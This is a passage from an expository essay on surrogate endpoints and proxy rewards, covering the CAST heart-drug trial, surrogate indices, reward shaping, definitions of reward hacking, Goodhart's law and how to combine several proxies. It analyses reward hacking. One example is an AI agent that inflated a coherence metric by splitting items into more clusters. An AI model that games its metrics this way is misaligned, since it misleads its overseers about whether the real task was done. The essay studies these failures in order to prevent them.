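A trial may need years to show whether a heart drug saves lives, so medical researchers often measure something earlier, such as blood pressure, and judge the drug by that. They call the earlier measure a surrogate endpoint. Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied when such judgments are sound, and they have found that a judgment can be unsound even when the surrogate is a cause of the outcome.

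### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* reports it, a measure is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks the definition into four conditions. If A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, they are:

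1. A affects Y.
2. A affects S.
3. Y depends on S.
4. For anyone who already knows S, knowing A adds no information about Y.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. Prentice stated it for the time until an event such as death:

λ(t | S, A) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the death rate at time t among patients who have survived until then. Two patients with the same surrogate readings so far must have the same death rate, even if one takes the drug and the other takes a placebo.

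The simplest causal graph that meets this condition is A → S → Y, with no other route from A to Y and no common cause of S and Y. Another route would let A affect Y without going through S, just as a policy could bypass the selected variables in Shi and Knox's graph. A common cause creates a different problem, and *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria doesn't account for it.

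Suppose S = A + U and Y = S + U, where A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and U is a patient's underlying health. The treatment raises S by 1, which raises Y by 1. But among untreated patients S equals U, so Y = 2S, and a researcher working from their records would expect the treatment to raise Y by 2. The fourth condition fails as well. An untreated patient with S = 3 has U = 3 and Y = 6, while a treated patient with S = 3 has U = 2 and Y = 5. The treatment therefore seems harmful when we compare patients with the same S, even though it raises every treated patient's Y by 1.

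Checking the fourth condition requires data on the true outcome under the treatment in question, which the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment can fail them for another. A guideline on trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. They are even harder to apply in reinforcement learning, where every policy tried during training is in effect a new treatment.

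### When a better surrogate comes with a worse outcome

A treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when the two are strongly and positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which VanderWeele (2013) discusses in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

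Let A be 1 if someone takes the action and 0 otherwise, and let S = A and Y = 2S − 3A.

| | S | Y |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| Action | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| No action, but S raised to 1 in some other way | 1 | 2 |

The action raises S, and each unit of S adds 2 to Y. But the action also directly reduces Y by 3, so it lowers Y by 1 overall. A researcher who had seen only the first and third rows would recommend the action.

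*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions VanderWeele suggests asking about a surrogate. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly. The second is whether a common cause might explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others.

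The last and least obvious possibility is that the upstream variable improves on average but worsens for the people whose outcome depends on it most. Suppose a minibus gets a new suspension. The ride becomes one unit smoother for the eight passengers in front, who don't notice jolts, and one unit rougher for the two at the back, who get sick and lose 5 points of comfort each. Average smoothness rises by 0.6 units. Since a unit of smoothness is worth 1 point of comfort on average across the ten passengers, we might expect average comfort to rise by 0.6 points, but it falls by 1 point. This happens even though the suspension does not harm comfort directly and no common cause affects both smoothness and comfort.

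Answering these questions takes judgment about how the treatment works. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can test using only observed data.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known real case. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), these beats were a known risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would reduce the risk. The trial recruited patients with at least six of these beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

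Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required response at 80 to 90 percent suppression of the arrhythmia. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in the patients who took them in the main trial.

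NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives the one-year figures.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths, over an average of 10 months | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Alive after one year | 90% | 95% |
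| No cardiac arrest or death from arrhythmia after one year | 93% | 96% |

Patients on the two drugs died at about 2.4 times the rate of those on placebo. The researchers stopped using these drugs in April 1989. They continued to test a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they ended that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* presents these drugs as an example of the paradox. The most likely explanation is that they did direct harm, perhaps by provoking more dangerous rhythms in damaged tissue while removing the extra beats. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors attributed the excess deaths to scars and poor blood supply left by the heart attacks, and arrhythmias caused two thirds of the deaths in the trial. Heart damage may also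 have been a common cause of extra beats and sudden death, and suppressing the beats would not repair that damage. The death counts show that the drugs' total effect was bad, but not whether suppressing the beats helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

The same reappraisal argues that doctors then generalized too far in the other direction. Most of the patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received treatment to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning, without relevant data, to other drugs of the same class and to other heart diseases.

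### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate can miss part of a treatment's effect, but several together may miss less. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method called the surrogate index on this basis. It has three steps:

1. In past records that include both the early measures S and the late outcome Y, fit a formula f(S, X) that predicts Y. X stands for background facts such as age.
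2. In a new experiment, where Y isn't available yet, calculate f(S, X) for each person.
3. Compare the average prediction for treated people with the average for untreated people. The difference estimates the treatment's effect on Y.

Suppose a taxi company changes how its cars drive and wants to know how many passengers will still be customers in a year. Its records give this formula for the chance that a passenger stays:

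0.30 + 0.05 × (rides in first month) − 0.10 × (complaints in first month)

The company assigns passengers to the old or the new driving at random. Passengers average 4.0 rides and 0.2 complaints under the old driving, which gives 0.48. They average 4.6 rides and 0.3 complaints under the new driving, which gives 0.50. After one month, the company can therefore estimate that the new driving will keep an extra 2 percent of its passengers. It would have estimated a gain of 3 percent from rides alone and a loss from complaints alone.

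*The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) requires that people of every background in the experiment had some chance of receiving each treatment, and that nothing unmeasured influenced both their treatment and their outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must also pass through the surrogates, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the surrogates as a group. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) adds the assumption of comparability, which means that people with the same surrogate values and background must have the same distribution of outcomes in the old records and in the new experiment.

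Athey and her colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates from the first year and a half closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. This is encouraging, but early and later employment are much more alike than jerk and collisions are.

Kallus and Mao (2020) are more sceptical. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, they write that the strong conditions on surrogates "almost always fail in practice", and they recommend observing the true outcome for at least some people and using the surrogates to make the estimate more precise. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) compares both kinds of method and explains that the surrogate index relies entirely on its prediction formula, so it is very efficient if the formula is right, but any error in the formula carries over into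 the estimate. Other methods use the outcomes observed so far to correct the predictions for everyone else.

In the taxi example, some passengers may have joined early enough for the company to know whether they stayed. Suppose the index predicts a gain of 3 points for them, but the real gain was 1, so the index was 2 points too high. Subtracting that error from the index's estimate of 2 points for all passengers gives a corrected estimate of 0, meaning the new driving makes no difference.

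*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* also criticizes the margins of error that researchers usually report for the index. Researchers calculate them as if the fitted weights, such as the 0.05 for rides, were exact. This leaves out the uncertainty in the weights, which can be the larger part of the total uncertainty when the index relies heavily on a measure that the treatment changes.

### A good predictor can be a bad reward

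The index estimates what a treatment will do. It may not be suitable as a reward for training a system, because even a measure that predicts perfectly can be harmful when a system is trained to raise it.

Suppose a tutoring program measures the hours, S, that each pupil spends on it. More motivated pupils spend more hours, and we assume that S equals their motivation, M. Motivation also helps them learn, but extra hours tire them, so we model their test score as Y = 2M − S. The school tries a mentoring scheme that raises motivation by 1.

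| | Motivation | Hours | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After mentoring | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No mentoring, but pop-up messages keep the pupil online | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the mentoring trial, every pupil's score equals her hours, so Prentice's fourth condition holds exactly and an index based on hours would predict the effect of mentoring without error. But a program rewarded for hours could raise them by sending pop-up messages, and each hour added this way would lower the score by 1. This effect doesn't appear in the trial data, because hours changed there only when motivation did.

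Searching through many options also makes ordinary prediction errors worse. Suppose a company uses an index to compare 1,000 changes that have no effect, and the index's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The change that looks best will typically appear to gain about 6.5 points, all of it error. Someone who tests one change chosen in advance doesn't face this problem. A training algorithm tries far more than 1,000 policies and keeps those that score well, so it tends to find the ones for which the index is most wrong.

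A designer can reduce the risk by measuring the true outcome under the trained policy and refitting the index before training continues. The car's designer can't measure that outcome until the car leaves the simulator.

### What happens when a means earns a little reward

A second warning comes from learning theory, in a case where the means is the only way to the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true will assign reward to eating vegetables even if Alice wants them only as a means to health.

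They show how much damage this can do in a world with three states.

| State | True reward for each step there | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains in the common state |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the end |
| End | M | Returns to the common state |

In the common state and at the means, the system can also choose to stay where it is. The best policy is always to move. It waits 1/ε steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. Each cycle earns M − 1, so the average reward per step is

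(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 999/102, or about 9.8. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, which gives an average of −1.

Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 50, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Staying at the means earns 50 per step, while moving earns (50 + 1,000)/102, or about 10.3, per step because reaching the end sends the system back for another long wait. Training on this reward produces the worst possible policy. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever the reward for the means is above about 9.9, which is less than 1 percent of the reward for the end.

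The theorem covers a particular way of mixing means and ends. Let r be the true reward and let V be the value of each state, meaning how much future reward the best policy can expect from there, compared with its long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, the true reward at the means is 1 lower than in the common state, but its value is about 979 higher because the end is only one step away. Even a small β therefore makes the means look attractive.

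Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof sets β to its minimum and takes ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². Because they choose M and ε after fixing the conflation, the theorem does not imply that every slight error ruins every task. For example, with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a β below about 0.011 does no harm.

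Staying at the means earns a proxy reward of roughly βM per step, while moving earns roughly εM because the system can only rarely reach the end. When M is large, staying earns more once β is slightly greater than ε. Marklund and colleagues draw two general warning signs from this: a highly rewarding state that the system can't visit often, and a promising but unrewarding state that it can visit freely.

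They also show how such a proxy can arise without anyone designing it. Developers often learn a reward by asking people to choose between short clips of behaviour, and people tend to choose the clip that ends in a more promising position. If people compare single steps this way, but the learning method assumes they are judging only the reward received during the clip, then with enough data the learned reward is V, apart from a constant. This is complete conflation, and in the three-state world it leads to the worst policy even when M is only slightly above 1.

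*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on people's choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy also describes a possible correction that assumes people's choices reflect both the reward in a clip and the value of its last state, and estimates the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

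Their theorem applies only to the three-state world, and they acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. Rewarding a means can also be useful. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid where a system has to eat as often as possible but can do so only when it isn't thirsty. In earlier work on a version of this task, the best-performing reward function included a small reward for not being thirsty. Food there is easy to revisit, so Marklund's first warning sign is missing. But if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as eating, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking.

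### Paying for progress and taking the payment back

The system in the three-state world collects the bonus for the means again on every step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a bonus in 1999 that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is an estimate of how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the true reward plus

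F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The system receives the potential when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves. The weekly bonus in the exercise programme described earlier has this form. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so they leave the ranking of policies unchanged if the last state has a potential of zero.

In the three-state world, suppose the means has a potential of 50, the other states have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. Entering the means then adds 50 to the reward, staying there adds 50 − 50 = 0, and moving on to the end subtracts 50. The additions and subtractions cancel over each cycle, so the average reward is still 9.8 for moving and −1 for staying.

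The potential can even be V itself, although using V as the reward was disastrous. At the means, moving then earns −1 plus a rise in value of about 10.8, or 9.8 in total, while staying earns −1. The system can recognize the better action immediately instead of waiting for the effect to show in its long-run average. In practice, nobody knows the exact V at the start. Marklund and colleagues describe related experiments by Knox and others with a learned reward that measures how good each action is compared with the best one. The exact version of this reward preserves the best policy, but systems trained on approximate versions did poorly.

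Knox says that people often overlook the method's assumptions. It assumes that the learning algorithm is tabular, meaning it keeps a separate record for each state. Real systems usually have too many states for that and generalize between them. It also assumes that the task is proper, which roughly means that every attempt is sure to end. The potential of the last state matters too. If a trip could end in two places with potentials of 10 and 0, an undiscounted bonus would give the first 10 more points, even if the passenger wanted to go to the second.

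The most serious limit on upstream substitution is that shaping only supplements the true reward. It can help a system learn faster from an outcome that the system eventually observes. But if the simulator can't measure passenger satisfaction, the true reward is missing, and the bonuses alone give every policy the same total, so the system can't use them to tell which policy is better.

Few designers seem to use a recognized safe method for rewarding heuristics, even where one would work. Knox and his colleagues studied a set of driving papers in depth, and eight of them rewarded heuristics for good driving. None of the eight used such a method or discussed whether its own was safe. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design rewards for the eating and drinking task. For 53 percent of them, the best policy under the finished reward differed significantly from what the expert intended.

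### Showing people the consequences before they judge

Another remedy is to simulate the later outcome. *RLHS* (2025) applies this to AI systems that advise people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so their ratings depend partly on what they expect to happen. A customer who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy may rate a confident promise highly, then find out a week later that the laptop can't run her software. In hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated account of the consequences before rating the advice.

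In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, users benefited significantly more from models trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes than from models trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction remained high. This supports the view that the timing of ratings causes some of the trouble. But the new ratings depend on the simulated events. If the simulator lacks information about which programs run on which laptops, it will show a satisfied customer even when the laptop can't run the program the customer needs. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple query may not capture the causal relationships in long processes with many stages.

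The car's designer could show people whole simulated trips, including the arrival, before asking which they prefer. Viewers would then see that a detour that seemed pleasant for the first five minutes made the passenger miss her flight. But watching a simulation would not make them feel sick, so their answers would reveal little about nausea.

### Whether causes are harder to game than symptoms

One argument for upstream variables is that they might be harder to game. A system can raise a passenger's star rating, which is a symptom of comfort, by offering discounts, but if it raises a cause of comfort, the passenger should be more comfortable. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, test this reasoning for decisions such as hiring and lending, where applicants change their behaviour in response to the decision rule.

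Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more become better engineers. If skilled engineers simply tend to contribute, applicants who contribute more gain nothing except a better chance of being hired. The two cases can produce the same correlation. Miller, Milli and Hardt measure a rule f by the improvement it causes:

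I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f − average of Y before

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say that it encourages gaming.

Y changes only when one of its causes changes, which gives some support to rewarding upstream variables. But a rule that rewards only an effect of Y can also encourage people to improve Y. Suppose study (X) improves skill (Y), skill raises a test score (Z), and the rule rewards only the score. People can study more, raise the score directly by cheating, or do both. Raising the score by 1 through cheating alone might take 0.625 units of effort, while combining cheating with half a unit of extra study takes 0.5 in total, because study makes the score easier to raise. People then study more, and average skill rises by 0.5. If studying made the score harder to raise, the same rule would lead people to study less, and skill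 would fall.

The effect of a reward therefore depends on both the causal graph and which behaviour is easiest. For a trained system, the easiest behaviour is the one the algorithm finds first and can improve with the least training. Star ratings might be a safe reward for a car that can change only its driving, but a bad one if the car can also offer discounts.

Miller and colleagues then prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires working out which variables cause which. Suppose a procedure always finds such a rule when one exists and reports failure when none does. Suppose also that an arrow of unknown direction joins contributions and skill, and that the procedure is used to look for a rule that improves skill when applicants can change only their contributions. It will find one if contributions cause skill and report failure if skill causes contributions,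 so the result shows which way the arrow points. Running the procedure once for each arrow is enough to find the directions of all the arrows in the graph.

The proof assumes that there is always some change to a cause that improves its effect on average. Under standard technical conditions, this holds when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail when a cause affects the outcome's spread but not its average. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible under the theorem. Designing them requires causal knowledge, though, and designers generally can't learn the direction of every causal link from correlations in existing records.

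Rewarding an upstream cause is also difficult in practice because the reward uses a measurement of the cause, and that measurement is itself an effect. A car rewarded for the gap its radar records could lengthen the gap, or it could learn to drive at angles where the radar misses the vehicle ahead. The second method games the reward even if longer gaps do prevent collisions.

To find out whether they do, the designer could set the gap at random on many test drives and count near misses or collisions. A simulator makes this safer and less expensive, but its results depend on the causes and effects its programmers built in. If the simulated drivers never cut into a long gap, the designer can't learn from the experiment how often real drivers would.

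## Diverse proxies: what makes a set hard to game

A car that learns to drive at angles where its radar misses the vehicle ahead is gaming a single measure. Shi and Knox's third remedy is to add more measures until gaming all of them becomes hard. Judging whether a set of proxies is hard to game requires an exact definition of gaming. Researchers have proposed two, and they lead to different conclusions.

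### Two definitions of gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how a proxy and the true reward rank policies. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true value.

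Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth some number of points to the owner and has a separate point value under the proxy.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | A plan with a higher proxy score is never worth less |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1; the bedroom and kitchen together score 0 and are worth 2 |
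| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The attic and bedroom score 2 and are worth 2.5; the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3 |

If the robot follows a fixed plan, the proxy in the first row can safely omit the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. But the proxy is hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 and is worth 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 60 percent of days, chosen at random, and doing nothing on the rest gets a higher average score, 1.2, but is worth only 1.2 on average.

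Skalse and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this happens in general. When a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum. For a finite list of policies, however, they show that other unhackable proxies always exist, as long as the policies don't all behave identically.

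This definition is strict, since one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never move between them. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a looser definition that starts from a base policy, such as the way people already drive. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Gaming occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes the opposite of the true reward, which would do harm if used for training but which nobody would have considered a reasonable proxy.

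Suppose a human housekeeper cleans all three rooms on half of all days and only the bedroom on the others. The owner values each clean room at 1 but checks only the attic, so the proxy is 1 when the true value is 3, and 0 when the true value is 1. The two are perfectly correlated, and the housekeeper's average true value is 2. A robot trained on this proxy may clean only the attic, which is worth 1. That is less than the housekeeper's average, so the robot is gaming the proxy. If the housekeeper had instead cleaned every room one day in ten and otherwise done nothing, the correlation would still be perfect, but the average would be only 0.3, and the same robot would be an improvement.

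The housekeeper never cleaned the attic alone, so the perfect correlation provides no information about that plan. *Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for policies that take only actions the base policy sometimes takes in the same states:

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. A robot restricted to the housekeeper's two routines would clean all three rooms every day. This would raise the proxy from 0.5 to 1 and the true value from 2 to 3, a gain of one standard deviation in each.

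The paper also tested a penalty for departing from the base policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the true reward depended on the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training on the proxy alone reduced this to −599.0 thousand, but adding the best version of the penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward.

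### Four ways a measure fails

Both definitions identify gaming by its result. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify its causes. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. They distinguish four types of failure:

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors.
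- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the measure's normal relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: somebody acts to raise the measure and, in doing so, breaks its connection with the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average but unlikely to be the best players. The car that sways through every bend to avoid jerk is an extremal failure. For the causal type, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a language model whose answers tend to be longer when they are more informative. Rewarding length produces longer answers without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial type with the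 possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

They add in a footnote that using several metrics "follows similar dynamics" and do not work out the details. The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each of k proxies equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of the k proxies has variance

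ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging four proxies with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four proxies reduce it only to 0.625, and even an unlimited number can't reduce it below 0.5, the variance with two independent proxies. If true values are also normally distributed with variance 1, a policy that scores 4 points above the mean on one proxy has an expected true value 2 points above the mean. If the policy averages the same score over four proxies, its expected true value is 3.2 points above the mean with independent errors, but only about 2.5 with correlated ones.

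The other types of failure also depend on what the proxies have in common. If a company fits four measures of comfort to the same records of human driving, all four may fail on a manoeuvre that no human driver has tried. Counting an answer's headings as well as measuring its length doesn't help either if both normally increase with informativeness but the model can increase them without making the answer more informative.

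### The condition a set has to meet

Shi and Knox's remedy amounts to requiring that any policy that training can reach and that passes every proxy in the set also serves the objective. To apply this requirement, the designer has to decide what score counts as passing each proxy and how well a policy must serve the objective.

The condition holds if no reachable bad policy passes every proxy. Another proxy therefore helps only if it rejects a bad policy that passes all the others. A second accelerometer beside the first may reject nothing new, while asking the passenger a single question might rule out the swaying car. Limiting training can also help. A penalty that keeps the car close to human driving makes fewer bad policies reachable, so a weaker set of proxies may be enough.

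A set of proxies that no policy passes also meets the condition, but it is useless. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes how adding metrics can lead to something like this. An AI agent was improving a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters, with cluster coherence as one of its measures. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more clusters, which left single items at the deeper levels. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a metric for the usability of the clusters. After that, no policy met the targets for coherence, purity and cluster size together in 15 runs covering more than 150 iterations. The paper concludes that the three targets were in structural conflict, so further tuning wouldn't have solved the problem.

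Here is an invented example of how much the overlap between errors matters. Suppose a company tests its car's policies with four proxies for comfort, and a bad policy has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent. Now suppose all four proxies use the same accelerometer, and 5 percent of bad policies cause discomfort that it can't detect. Those policies pass all four. The other 95 percent can still pass by separate errors, and to keep each proxy's overall pass rate at 10 percent, their chance of passing any one must be about 5.3 percent. Their chance of passing all four is less than 0.001 percent, so the total is still about 5 percent.

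The shared error makes a bad policy 500 times as likely to pass, although each proxy is as accurate as before. Adding a fifth proxy that uses the same accelerometer would leave that chance at about 5 percent. A fifth proxy with the same 10 percent pass rate but independent errors, perhaps based on passengers' reports, would reduce it to about 0.5 percent. Testing the proxies one at a time would not reveal this difference, so the company has to look at which bad policies pass each proxy and how much those groups overlap.

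### Why searching makes the overlap matter more

These percentages describe one policy chosen at random, but training compares many. If each bad policy independently passes the full set with probability q, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Bad policies tried | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

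Independent errors only delay the problem. The result also depends on how many good policies the search finds. Suppose only one policy in 10,000 gives a comfortable ride, and that policy always passes. About 500 bad policies pass alongside it with the shared error, but only about one does with independent errors, so in that case a policy that passes has roughly an even chance of being good.

Real training is probably worse than this, because it adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the score rather than picking policies at random. A small movement that the accelerometer misses can therefore grow, provided the score improves at each step.

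Searching for the policy with the highest proxy score would be safe if the proxy were never far wrong. Suppose the proxy and the true value use the same scale and differ by at most e for every policy the system could adopt. The policy with the highest proxy score then has a true value within 2e of the best possible, because the proxy can overrate that policy by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a small error on tested examples does not provide this guarantee, since optimization may reach policies where the error is much larger. According to *Correlated Proxies*, many realistic proxies differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful e exists for them.

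El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimizing a measure too far depends on how quickly the probability of a difference between the measure and the goal falls as the difference grows (the tail of the distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

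For example, suppose policies' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The proxy measures these values exactly, except that for one policy in 1,000 a sensor fault adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 points. A company that tries 10 policies will almost certainly see no faults, and the policy it chooses will be worth about 9 on average. A company that tries 10,000 will see about ten faults and will usually choose the policy with the largest one. In the weak form, the faults have nothing to do with how the car drives, and that policy is worth about 5 on average, the same as one picked at random. If violent driving causes the faults, the chosen policy may be worth almost nothing, which is worse than picking at random.

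In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because a gap between the developer's intention and the trained objective is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for anything milder. They also argue that developers should accept a limit on optimization because they can't tell in advance how much will cause the break. The second claim is easier to support than the first. Nobody has measured the tails of these gaps for real systems, and that lack of knowledge isn't evidence that the errors have long tails. Even without such evidence, designers have good reason to prefer proxies with a known limit on their error, such as scores capped at a fixed maximum.

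### Sums, minimums and thresholds

A set of proxies can meet the condition and still fail if the designer combines the scores badly. The condition concerns policies that pass every proxy, but Shi and Knox's reward adds the scores together, so a policy doesn't have to pass every proxy to earn the highest total. Suppose two policies have these scores out of 10:

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 | Sum | Minimum | At least 5 on each? |
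|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | no |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | yes |

Policy A wins under the sum but loses under the minimum. If A is bad and only proxy 3 detects this, adding proxy 3 achieves nothing if the designer uses the sum. Giving proxy 3 a weight above 4/3 would put B ahead here. But if the other scores have no upper limit, a system can always offset a zero on proxy 3 by raising them.

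Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem in employment. They asked why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Their explanation is that workers divide their effort among several tasks, so paying for results in one can draw effort away from the others. A tutor on a fixed wage might spend five hours a week preparing pupils for tests and five teaching them to think for themselves. A bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all ten on preparation. Her pupils can then end up worse educated, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

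In that example, a task loses effort because nobody measures it. A weighted sum can also draw effort away from a measured task, because a system will neglect proxy 3 whenever the same effort adds more to the total through proxies 1 and 2. The employer's solution doesn't carry over directly, since a tutor on a fixed wage still has professional habits, but a system that receives the same reward for everything learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is to start from a policy that already behaves acceptably and limit how far training can change it.

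The minimum has its own drawbacks. Scores of (6, 6, 6) beat (5.9, 10, 10), so a tiny shortfall on one proxy outweighs large gains on the others. The comparison also depends on the scales, because measuring noise in different units may change which score is lowest. And if a sensor breaks and always reads zero, every policy has a minimum of zero and the system can't learn from the other proxies. Thresholds avoid some of these problems, because 5.9 passes if the standard is 5. But a pass or fail result doesn't indicate how to improve a failing policy.

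The better rule depends on what the scores represent. A passenger who wants speed, comfort and a low price may accept a less comfortable ride for a large discount, so adding the scores for these three objectives can be right if her preferences meet the conditions for a sum. But if two proxies for comfort indicate an excellent ride and a third indicates a terrible one, at least one of them is probably wrong, and averaging them assumes that the errors will cancel. A cautious designer could take the minimum of the proxies for each objective and then add those minimums. The next section describes experiments that compared averages and minimums using several learned reward models.

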